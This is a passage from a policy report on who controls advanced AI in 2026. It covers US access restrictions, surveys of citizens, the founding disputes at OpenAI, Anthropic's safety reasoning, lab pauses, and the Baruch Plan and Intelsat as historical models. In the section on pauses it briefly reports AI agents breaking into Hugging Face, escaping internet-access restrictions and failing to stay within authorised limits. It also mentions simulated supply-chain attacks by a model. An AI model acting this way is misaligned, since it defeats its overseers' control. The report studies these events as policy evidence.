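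The government's decision two weeks later is more informative, because it was made with time to choose. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a list of "trusted" American organisations. The list had more than 100 members, including many of the country's largest companies, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Foreign citizens who worked for a listed organisation could use the model too. Companies not on the list still needed a licence.

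Access therefore came to depend on whether an American organisation approved by Washington was responsible for the user, rather than on the user's nationality. The November chip rule uses nearly the same test. In late June, a French citizen at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, but a French bank, or presumably the French finance ministry, would have had to apply. The stated fear was of military intelligence services in China, Russia and similar countries, which does not explain why a retailer in Ohio should get access before France. One possible explanation is that the approved organisations ran critical infrastructure in the United States, and the government wanted them to fix their weaknesses first. That would be a preference for its own citizens, which most people expect of a government, though an ally's citizens can reasonably take note of it.

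Governments outside the United States got some access to the most capable models, but in the best documented case the access was for testing. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model by the British government's AI Security Institute. Testing helps Britain learn what the model can do and prepare for its dangers, but it gives Britain none of the four parts of control outside its own territory. British officials can warn OpenAI or the American government about what they find, but they can't make either of them act.

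A foreign agency that wants to use a restricted model, and not just study it, may need permission from both the company and the US government. OpenAI, for example, invites security teams to apply through its Daybreak programme for access to GPT‑6 Cyber, a model announced in November 2026 that finds and fixes software flaws. The US government can overrule a company's decision to grant access, as it did with Anthropic. In June it also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Reuters reports that OpenAI agreed. Even with both permissions, the agency could not keep the model if relations broke down, because the weights stay with the company.

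### Programmes for domestic AI

In The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the June order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that Washington would not use this leverage. Gomez had a commercial interest in saying so, since companies like his offer other countries an alternative to the American giants. But he was right that Washington had now used its leverage.

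Many governments have begun to pay for AI they can control themselves, which they call sovereign AI. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion for up to five very large data centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. India has paid domestic companies to train models in Indian languages. These projects cost far less than the leading American companies spend, and nobody involved expects them to produce the first superintelligence. Their main purpose is to keep services such as hospitals and tax offices running if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

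So these national AI programmes are mostly a response to the fear that a rival will control AI, even where the "rival" is an ally. They are also partly ordinary industrial policy, because data centres bring construction work and a government can announce them before an election. There is little sign that these governments want control so that they can decide for everybody, as in step 2.

Sovereign AI projects also struggle to escape the dependence they are meant to end. A European data centre will almost certainly need chips designed by American companies. In Southeast Asia, the November rule makes this dependence clear. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that the rule would weigh most heavily on businesses with Chinese-owned customers and on "anyone who wants to own their own chips", including sovereign AI projects. Companies that rent from an American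 cloud provider would be less affected. Renting is therefore the cheapest and quickest way for Singapore to use advanced AI, but it also gives the country the least control.

It is not yet clear whether this pushes countries towards independence or resignation. Each cut-off strengthens the case for domestic AI, but licence requirements make it harder to build. The Straits Times expects data centre investment in Malaysia and Thailand to slow but spending on sovereign AI to continue.

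### What citizens say they want

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three randomly assigned features: whether it aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would regulate AI "at the national level" or "at the international level". Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

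People slightly preferred international regulation. They were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it was international, compared with 12 points if it put safety first. The 3-point figure includes pairs in which both proposals had the same level of regulation. When the levels differed, the international proposal won by roughly 53 per cent to 47. The preference for international regulation was strongest for military AI.

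Among the seven countries, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. The United States and China, whose publics did not favour international rules, are also the two countries with a realistic chance of controlling the most advanced AI. This fits the idea that people are less willing to share when their country has a better chance of winning. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to contradict their government in an online survey, although their government officially supports a world body.

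Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that governments are out of step with their citizens, but this is doubtful for the two leading powers on the question of national versus international rules. Americans in this survey were evenly divided on that question, so a president who refuses to join an international regulator isn't defying them. He departs from them much more clearly when he puts innovation before safety or praises self-regulation by AI companies. American respondents were among those who most strongly preferred safety, and they wanted government authorities rather than technology firms to develop the rules.

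Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, seem to have found more American support for international control. They surveyed 2,000 US adults through a RAND panel in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Even so, when asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, more than half of those who picked a type of organisation chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

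Support for a public-private partnership should not count as support for an international body, because such a partnership could be entirely American, for example a joint venture between the Pentagon and OpenAI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as a way of expressing no opinion, but it could equally come from people who trust nobody on the list. The list also left out independent experts and non-profit organisations, the groups that Americans trust most to ensure guardrails on AI, according to Fathom's *AI Governance*, a survey report by an American non-profit.

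Sargent and colleagues also looked at which attitudes went with which choices. Their model compares the odds of choosing each organisation with the odds of choosing "none of the above", holding other factors constant. Respondents who scored their concern about China nine points higher had about 3.4 times the odds of choosing the US government, but concern about China had no clear effect on choosing a multinational partnership. Respondents who valued monitoring nine points more highly had about 6.5 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, but only 2.7 times the odds of choosing the US government. Concern about China thus tended to go with support for American control and concern about safety with support for shared control, though most respondents gave high scores to both.

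Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, just after the Anthropic order. It found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not at all important. The first two groups add up to 77 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the RAND panel who scored 6 or more, so the apparent difference in enthusiasm between the two surveys may mostly reflect where each group of researchers set the cutoff.

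Fathom's survey comes closest to testing the argument. Respondents supported international coordination on AGI, but support dropped sharply when they were told the United States would be ceding control. Fathom concludes that Americans want safeguards, but not if that means giving up speed, control or American leadership.

### How one person could give all these answers

In these surveys, Americans want an international body but seem unwilling to give it any power. These answers don't contradict each other, because the questions were about different things.

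| | Mentions US leadership or control | Offers a shared option | States what sharing would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg, choice of proposals | No | Yes | No |
| Sargent and colleagues, choice of operator | No, but other questions did | Yes | No |
| Pew Research Center, importance of leading | Yes | No | No |
| Fathom, coordination on AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leading in AI is also different from controlling it. Suppose a woman in Ohio wants American companies to build the best models in the world. She would like international inspectors to check those models and the Chinese ones for dangerous abilities, but she doesn't want the body that employs them to decide what American companies may build. She would have the United States share control over safeguards and keep the rest. She can consistently tell Pew that leadership is very important, choose the international proposal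 in one survey and the multinational partnership in another, and turn against coordination when Fathom mentions ceding control.

The questions also don't specify the partners. Respondents could take "multinational partnership" to mean a group of democracies, a body that includes China, or even a partnership of multinational companies. Their answers would probably change a great deal if China were named as a member, as answers did when researchers attributed the same disarmament plan to Reagan and then to Gorbachev.

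A fairer test would include what each country would give up. If Americans are told that they would give up some control, but not that China would give up the same, they are right to dislike the deal. Researchers could ask one random group about ceding US control, and another about an agreement under which the United States and China both cede control to the same inspectors. If support recovered in the second group, the drop that Fathom found would mostly reflect fear of a rival having control. If it didn't, Americans would seem to value US control for its own sake, as claimed in step 2.

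### Who the nation is

None of these surveys asked people to rank control by their own country, shared control and control by a rival, so none directly tests step 2 as a claim about citizens. They do show how much the ranking would depend on who was asked. In the Pew survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent on the Democratic side. The figure was 56 per cent among people aged 65 or over and 26 per cent among those under 30. A politician who says that "America" must dominate AI is describing a strong preference held by a minority of the public, though by a majority on the Republican side.

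Policy has not followed these divisions closely. Biden, a Democrat, also tried to keep advanced AI technology from adversaries, and his chip rule covered more countries than Trump's does. This suggests that the preference for control comes more from officials' view of the state's security than from voters, who mostly have not demanded it.

Citizens and their governments also seem to disagree about who is ahead in AI. Trump says the United States is leading by a lot, but Pew found that only 12 per cent of Americans thought their country was more advanced than China in developing AI. Another 36 per cent thought China was ahead, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent weren't sure. With the values used earlier, sharing is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of winning below 60 per cent. A president who puts it at 80 per cent should therefore refuse to share,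 while a voter who puts it at 40 per cent should favour sharing, even if both want the same things for their country.

The president probably has better information, since he gets intelligence reports and most voters don't. But he also has more reason to overrate his chances, and if he is wrong, the voter's policy would have served the country better. It is therefore safest to read "national" interest in this argument as the interest the government in office pursues, given the odds it believes it faces. That reading is enough for steps 2 and 5, because governments sign treaties and issue licences, but it doesn't justify a government's claim that its citizens would refuse to share.

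Their support could still disappear quickly. If Fathom is right, opponents would only have to describe an agreement as giving up American control. Supporters would need to explain just as briefly what China was giving up and how others could check that it had done so.

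## Corporate control: why companies want to build it themselves

Governments can share control of AI only if they have it, and in 2026 private companies still made most of the decisions about the most advanced systems. Companies also want to keep control, but for different reasons. Unlike a country, which still has its territory and taxpayers if it loses a race, a company that falls behind may not survive, because investors stop paying for its chips and its best researchers leave for the leader.

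A company also bears less of the harm it might do. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the world as a whole should expect to lose from the release. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it still expects to profit.

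Profit doesn't explain everything, since several founders said they were frightened of AI before there was any money in it. Elon Musk, who had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he was building it anyway because it was "happening whether I do it or not" and he would rather take part than watch. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, quotes him as an example of a common way of thinking.

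### "Someone other than Google"

A lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI has made public an unusually detailed record of founders discussing control. OpenAI published many of the emails itself, with some passages blacked out, so the selection partly reflects its side of the case.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz govern it. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and "the 5 of us would decide" when it wasn't obvious what that meant. Musk replied, "Agree on all" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

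Under Altman's plan, the world would have owned this technology but had no say in it. He meant to share the benefits and promised to support regulation, but his plan was still what this report calls own control, in this case by a charity. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, made a similar distinction in January 2016. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

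Musk was afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had written that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". A founder who follows that rule will nearly always think he is in a close race with somebody dangerous, though it may be a good rule for a start-up trying to hire quickly.

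### The founders' quarrel

By 2017 the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computers, and they agreed to set up a for-profit company. They then had to decide who would control it.

Musk proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but said this would change quickly. The board would grow to perhaps sixteen people, and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that since Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, it would be a bad idea to create a structure that let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

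This is the commitment problem of step 3 inside a single company. Sutskever and Brockman worried that Musk would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary", a concern that didn't require them to think he was lying about his plans. They rejected his argument that their ability to leave would restrain him, because a company close to AGI would matter more than any of its staff. A contract might have helped, but Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign anything to that effect. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was a defendant, so he had an incentive to portray Musk unfavorably.

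Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Altman too. In the same email, they asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years. Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough, and he left the following February. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the episode as a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

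OpenAI (2024) presents the emails as proof that its founders refused to give one man control of AGI, and its counterclaims (OpenAI, 2025) add that they would not "bow to Musk's demands for control". That seems a fair description of September 2017, but the emails also show some of the self-serving judgement in step 4. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. He added that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. More than eight years later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

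The courts have not decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission by turning to profit. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his main claims too late, and the judge agreed. The jurors did not decide on the accusations themselves, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk announced an appeal but had not filed it by about 10 August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account.

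The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and his company xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. On 1 July she appointed a mediator to help the two sides settle (MLex, 2026). In a separate case, xAI accused OpenAI of poaching engineers to get its trade secrets. A court dismissed the case, and xAI appealed in August (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).

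### The careful developer's argument

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has published the clearest version of the case for building something you consider dangerous. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, the company calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, it prefers that the leading developers include some who care most about safety. The argument needs four premises:

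1. Somebody will build powerful AI even if this company does not.
2. A careful developer can do more good at the front than behind it or outside the race.
3. This company is more careful than the companies it would displace.
4. Its entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

The second premise has some merit. Safety researchers need access to the newest models, and competitors pay more attention to a rival than to a charity. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI quickly promised to do the same, which it probably would not have done if the promise had come from a university.

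The third and fourth premises are harder to defend once several companies hold them. Suppose two companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A third company thinks the chance would be 10 per cent if it won. If it enters, each company has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the extra haste adds 2 percentage points to everyone's risk. By the third company's estimate, the overall risk falls from 20 per cent to about 18.7, so it should enter. If it is no more careful than the others, the risk rises to 22 per cent. If two more founders make the same mistake, the risk reaches 26 per cent, even though each believes he has reduced it.

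Something like this sequence has happened, though nobody can measure the risks. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google. Some of its staff left to start Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever has since founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. Each new company made the first premise, that someone else will build AI anyway, truer, because the companies that make this argument are also the competitors it refers to when others make it.

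Founders can overestimate how careful they are without deceiving themselves. Suppose ten groups of engineers make honest guesses about how dangerous AGI would be, some too high and some too low. The groups with the highest guesses find other work, and those with the lowest start companies. The companies will tend to underestimate the danger, even though the ten guesses were right on average. *Making Sense of the Death Race* similarly observes that some people in 2015 expected superintelligence to be very hard to control, but none of them founded OpenAI.

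Being more careful than a competitor is also a low standard. The careful developer's argument could justify a project with a 24 per cent chance of catastrophe if a rival's project had a 25 per cent chance. Dario Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 per cent. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

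### Pausing only with a lead

If Anthropic's argument is sincere, the company should slow down when its own tests show danger. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for increasingly capable models, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

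This change is sensible because if a careful company stops, a careless one may carry on and finish first. Stopping also does more good when the company is far ahead, as some of the race models implied. But if every company adopted the new policy, nobody in a close race would ever pause, however dangerous the AI models became. A company that wanted to be able to pause would first have to race to get well ahead.

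OpenAI has shown that a company can stop some of its work without waiting for others. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

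Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a consensus among AI developers that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. These pauses suggest that a laboratory can risk a delay of a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about a delay of a year, in which a company might lose its customers and staff. OpenAI also decided for itself when to pause and what counted as a good enough reason to resume. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the big training run, and Pachocki published his warning about going at full speed three days later.

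### Asking others to slow the race

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

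The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter doesn't ask for a pause, so signing it committed nobody to slowing down. It is still evidence that not everyone inside these companies wants to win at any cost, because many of the signatories would presumably lose money if the race slowed.

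Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

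These proposals would require companies to give up very different amounts of control. A company gives up control only if somebody else can overrule it. Inspection lets outsiders see what a company is doing, but the company still makes the final decision on all four parts of control. A common pace would take away part of the company's decision about what to build.

| | What the company gives up | What companies had offered by late 2026 |
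|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Some secrecy | Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators, and six companies promised outside audits |
| A common pace | Some freedom to decide what to build and how fast | Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea, but no company accepted a specific limit |
| Control | The last word on at least one kind of decision | Amodei asked for an American agency that could block models |

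In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as slow. It called for compulsory outside testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, The Decoder reports. Anthropic would give up real control, since the agency would have the final say on some decisions about access. But the agency would be American, and its rules would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also argues that AI needs both voluntary steps by companies and binding action by governments.

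In its 2018 charter, OpenAI voluntarily promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and a company that thinks it is the most careful developer will rarely decide that a rival does.

Companies' willingness to accept inspection may also depend on who can demand it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but a legal requirement would also stop it from dismissing an evaluator, as it can when the audit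 is voluntary.

### Companies against their own governments

Governments have their own reasons to override companies. The US government can cut off access to a model within hours, as the June order to Anthropic showed, and it can also try to force a company to supply a model.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over limits the company wanted to put on military uses of its models. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions the dispute. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement that February, Amodei said officials had threatened to make the company remove these limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

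Each side had a reasonable claim. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's chief executive, and few people would want a supplier to decide how their army fights. But a government that can force a company to drop its safeguards escapes one of the checks on its own power. Anthropic may have been closer than the government to public opinion on autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. In every country, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of the six military uses of AI in the survey.

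The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 was much friendlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. No court can enforce these promises, though Trump called them "morally binding". The accord let the government claim to have acted without passing a law, and it left the final decisions to the companies. It gave Amodei some of the inspection he had asked for in June, but no agency with the power to block a model.

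The companies that wanted a common pace got a discouraging answer from Washington. "We can't pause," Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Axios quotes him alongside the companies' pleas for someone to restrain them all. A company may be sincere when it says it would slow down if its government made its competitors do the same, and so may a government that says it would slow down if China did, but nobody slows down while each waits for someone else to act.

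### What a treaty needs from companies

American competition law makes it difficult for companies to agree on a pace without the government. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was then at a think tank, wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even sharing safety information could put rival developers in breach of antitrust law. He therefore wants a government or an authorised private body to act as the go-between. An agreement to delay new products would presumably look even more like a cartel, so companies that want a common limit need a law that permits it, and probably one that requires it.

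Governments need the companies just as much, because a treaty binds states but companies run most of the data centres. Suppose the United States promises to limit training, and five American companies each have a 90 per cent chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is only 59 per cent. In the Share or Keep game, a state would share only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its partner would too. China could therefore believe the American president was sincere and still refuse, because he couldn't guarantee that the companies would comply. If law and inspection raised each company's chance of complying to 95 per cent, the chance that all five comply would be 77 per cent, which is above the two-thirds threshold.

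Such a law would have to give officials the power to enter data centres, see training plans and stop a training run. It should probably apply to companies rather than to particular models. Ball prefers this for domestic rules because developers update their models almost weekly, and a definition of "frontier model" soon goes out of date. The problem would be worse for a treaty, which takes years to amend.

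Companies can also make governments less willing to sign a treaty. A developer that wants cheap electricity, light regulation or protection from foreign competitors has a strong incentive to tell officials that the country must win the AI race. In its statement defending itself against Musk, OpenAI also wrote that it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. In July 2026 Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than American ones, and he called for a crackdown on large-scale copying of models by distillation. The warning may be right, but the crackdown would also protect Anthropic's business.

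*Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that fear of China is often an excuse, because people didn't cite it when OpenAI began. That is right about 2015, when the feared rival was Google, but concern about China soon followed. In July 2017 Musk sent his co-founders an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI from non-profit to for-profit company to "Government project (when: ??)".

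A company that convinces its government that national survival depends on AI also gives the government a reason to take control of the company. Companies could then lose, among other things, foreign customers like those Anthropic had to cut off in June. They therefore have a commercial reason to support international rules that would keep those markets open, as long as the rules also bind their competitors.

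## Shared ownership: past projects and proposals for advanced AI

Even when the same rules bind every company, each model still has one owner. Some researchers have proposed that governments jointly own the leading AI project, or at least open it to foreign partners. Governments considered joint ownership for atomic energy in 1946 but failed to agree. In 1964 they adopted it for communications satellites, and the most detailed plan for AGI copies that arrangement.

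"Sharing" an AI project can mean very different things. For example, the United States might bring Japan into an American AGI project. If Japan gets 5 per cent of the profits and cheap use of the model, it has a share of the benefits. If Japanese officials attend monthly meetings where the Americans hear their views and then decide, the United States is consulting Japan. If the project can't release a model until Japan agrees, the two countries have pooled control over releases. Pooled control means a partner can block or overrule the leader on at least one of the four parts of control.

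Only pooled control is shared control in the sense of step 2. A country with no hope of winning a race might reasonably accept money or a chance to be heard instead, but whoever leads the race would then still make all the final decisions.

### The Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. That March, a group of advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer recommended an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and do all dangerous nuclear work itself, because the advisers doubted that inspectors could monitor national programmes. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no government would end up with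 most of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would have handed over its bombs in stages.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators, with no veto for members of the UN Security Council. The advisers had said nothing about punishment because they didn't want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 14 June Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

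Baruch's plan would have started with a survey of Soviet nuclear resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. Both plans would have ended with no national bombs, but whichever side moved first would be exposed if the other stopped halfway.

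Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of steps in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have collected the Soviet information and then walked out. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, made the same complaint at the time. He compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

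The order of steps matters only if both sides want the plan completed. Suppose the Soviet Union values a completed plan at 6, an arms race at 2, and giving up its secrets before the United States abandons the plan at 0. It should accept Baruch's sequence if it thinks the United States has more than a one in three chance of finishing. Smaller steps, with each side giving up a little at a time, could lower the chance it requires. But if Stalin valued a race at 7 because he wanted his own bomb, no order of steps would have persuaded him.

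Most historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think Stalin was in that position. He committed fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project. According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides in 1946 that his country wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside interference.

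The American side deserves some of the blame too. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch also spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto. Several American critics thought this was pointless, because a veto couldn't stop other countries from going to war with a violator. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that the whole plan was a propaganda ploy, while the foreword to the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it an "early, serious attempt" at control. Both descriptions could be right, because Oppenheimer's group seems to have believed in its plan, and the people who presented it mostly gave up once Moscow rejected their terms. In the final vote, on 31 December 1946, ten countries voted in favour and none against, but the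 Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that fewer causes would have been enough to produce it.

One of these causes was that many American officials overestimated how long their monopoly on the bomb would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. But two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Better estimates would have made American officials more willing to share, but they might still have refused. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even for humanity's good.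 That explanation fits Stalin better than it fits the Americans, many of whom thought they could safely wait.

A similar plan for AI would have the same problem with the order of steps. It would also be harder to confirm that a country had done its part, since a country can't prove that it has kept no secret copy of a model's weights. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more stops being useful. A leader in AI might therefore never feel that it has enough to stop and share.

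### Intelsat

In 1964, eighteen years after Baruch's speech, the United States did share control of a strategic technology through Intelsat, a new international organisation that owned and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone. An American company had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, and the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology.

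Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by researchers who favour the model for AGI, explains America's decision to share ownership of Intelsat mainly by the Cold War. President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick victory after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and a network that developing countries joined willingly would do more for America's image than one imposed on them. The alternative was a private network run by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mostly rich countries. The satellites also needed ground stations, which other governments had to build or permit.

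Rivalry with the Soviet Union made the United States more willing to share with other countries. A government concerned about relative gains has reason to avoid a deal with its rival, but it may favour one with third countries that might otherwise turn to the rival. An American president worried about China's offer of a world AI organisation could reason the same way.

Members voted in proportion to their use of the system, which the negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement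 fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could then only delay a decision if the other three sided with the United States. Members therefore shared control in a limited way, and in practice they made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's founders had signed an interim agreement and promised to negotiate a permanent one. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could have no more than 40 per cent of the votes however much it used the system. The American company that had managed the network began to hand that role over to Intelsat, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. The United States had accepted all this in advance in exchange for a fast agreement that let it make the important early choices, such as what type of satellite to use.

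The United States kept its promise to share more power later, which looks like a counterexample to step 3. But everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, and by the 1970s the other members were in a stronger position to insist on the change. A country whose lead in AI was growing would be under less pressure to keep such a promise, and Forethought acknowledges that it might be less willing to make the trade at all.

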